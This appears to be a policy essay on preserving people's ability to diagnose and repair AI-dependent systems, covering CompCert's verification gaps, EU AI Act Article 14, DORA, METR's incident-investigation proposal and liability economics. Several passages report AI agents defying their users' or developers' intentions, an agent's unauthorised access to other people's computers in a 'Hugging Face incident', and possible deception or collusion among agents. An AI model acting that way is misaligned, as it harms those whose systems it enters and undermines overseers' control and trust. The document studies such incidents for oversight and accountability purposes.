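CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, is a working example, although people wrote its proofs. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France developed it with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in total. Some were in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but after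 six years of processor time they had found no case in which the latest version silently produced wrong code.

Yang and colleagues also found a gap in the specification. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits that the chip reserves for it. The proof did not rule this out because the mathematical description of the chip omitted the limit. Another program happened to catch the mistake before it could do harm.

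A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete. An operator can reduce this danger by collecting past failures and checking that the specification would have forbidden each one, but that does little about failures nobody has thought of.

Writing specifications is slow, skilled work that remains even when AI systems write the proofs. For many systems, nobody knows how to write a specification. A rule such as "don't flatter the user" is hard to state as exactly as "never point the address at nothing," so this method offers very little to someone repairing a chatbot.

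### What European law requires

Two European laws come close to requiring that people be able to repair the systems they depend on. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must provide such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

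- understand its abilities and limits, and detect and address anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring repair when it says overseers must be able to "address" malfunctions, but an overseer could presumably do that by switching the system off. The article therefore covers the ability to notice problems, refuse the system's output and stop the system. It doesn't require that anyone be able to find the cause of a fault, or that the operator be able to keep working after the system is stopped. A hospital could comply in full and still have no practical way to manage without the system.

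An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. An AI agent that repairs an ordinary company's software would probably not count as high-risk.

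The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. A firm that uses an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have a tested plan for moving the service to another supplier, or bringing it in-house, without disrupting its business. Firms must also keep backups and test their recovery plans at least once a year.

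DORA goes further than Article 14 on diagnosis, because it requires firms to identify, document and address the root causes of technology incidents. But it doesn't specify who or what must do this work. A bank could comply by using one company's AI agent to find every root cause and planning to switch to another company's agent if the first became unavailable. The two laws require that people be able to stop a system or leave a supplier, but not that they be able to repair anything themselves. DORA's yearly test would be a convenient place to add a repair requirement, since a regulator could ask firms to run part of the test without AI.

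### Independent investigators

In the United States, much of the debate since July 2026 has been about who gets to investigate. On 28 July, METR published a proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. Under the proposal, AI companies would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents defied their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or at least review deep investigations of the most serious ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four companies in May.

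Investigators would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would fix it. METR suggests that investigators might remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. This could confirm a cause they had otherwise inferred only from patterns found after the event, but each test requires retraining a model.

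The inquiry at OpenAI, which reported four weeks later, fell well short of this.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Investigators can run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | OpenAI had deactivated the main model |
| They have complete transcripts | They had a minority at first and nearly all by the third visit |
| They can search the training data for similar behaviour | How the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit |
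| A full investigation may take weeks or months | They had six days |

METR accepts that the public may need basic facts sooner and suggests a narrower first inquiry to provide them. Its proposal would mainly help with diagnosis, by testing a developer's explanation before everyone relied on it. It would not give an operator's own staff any practice.

Such an investigation still depends on the developer's consent. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first is Accenture, a consulting firm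 that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial dealings with the company they examine.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator instead. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes their model, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after an air accident and requires airlines to preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena would limit each inquiry to one incident, require a clear trigger and protect some confidential information. This seems the better design, because a developer that can choose its investigators can also keep evidence from them.

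### Will competition punish operators who pay for this?

The main objection to all these measures is that they cost money every year and pay off rarely, so competition will reward operators who skip them. To see how strong this objection is, suppose a company can keep a reserve of engineers for $500,000 a year. Each year there is a 5% chance of a failure that its machines cannot repair, and the engineers would shorten that outage by 100 hours. Each hour of outage costs the company $50,000.

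The reserve then saves the company an average of 0.05 × 100 × $50,000, or $250,000, a year, which is half what it costs. A rival without a reserve can charge less and has about a 60% chance of going ten years without needing one.

If the outage also costs the company's customers $150,000 an hour, the reserve saves the company and its customers a combined $1 million a year, twice its cost. But the company will not pay for the reserve unless it bears some of its customers' losses. It would break even on the reserve if it had to compensate them for a third of those losses.

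The usual reply, that outages and lawsuits cost money too, therefore holds for only some measures. Operators install bad releases often enough that a rehearsed rollback soon pays for itself. Meta makes its teams practise recovery though no law requires it, and an hour's outage there is expensive enough to justify a lot of practice. Competition threatens AI-free drills and simpler designs much more, because their main benefit comes only when the AI systems that do the repairs fail.

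Liability could make up the difference, but so far it is mostly a proposal. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability rules as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The group wants a court order against unauthorised access to other people's computers and is not asking for damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), so the case will not put a price on an outage even if the group wins.

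Hawley's rule would also make the developer pay, although the operator decides whether to keep the engineers. A hospital that expected its AI supplier to pay for every outage would have less reason to employ technicians. To preserve people's ability to make repairs, the rule would have to make the operator pay for the hours of outage that a reasonable fallback would have prevented. The operator's insurer could estimate those hours from the times recorded in the operator's drills.
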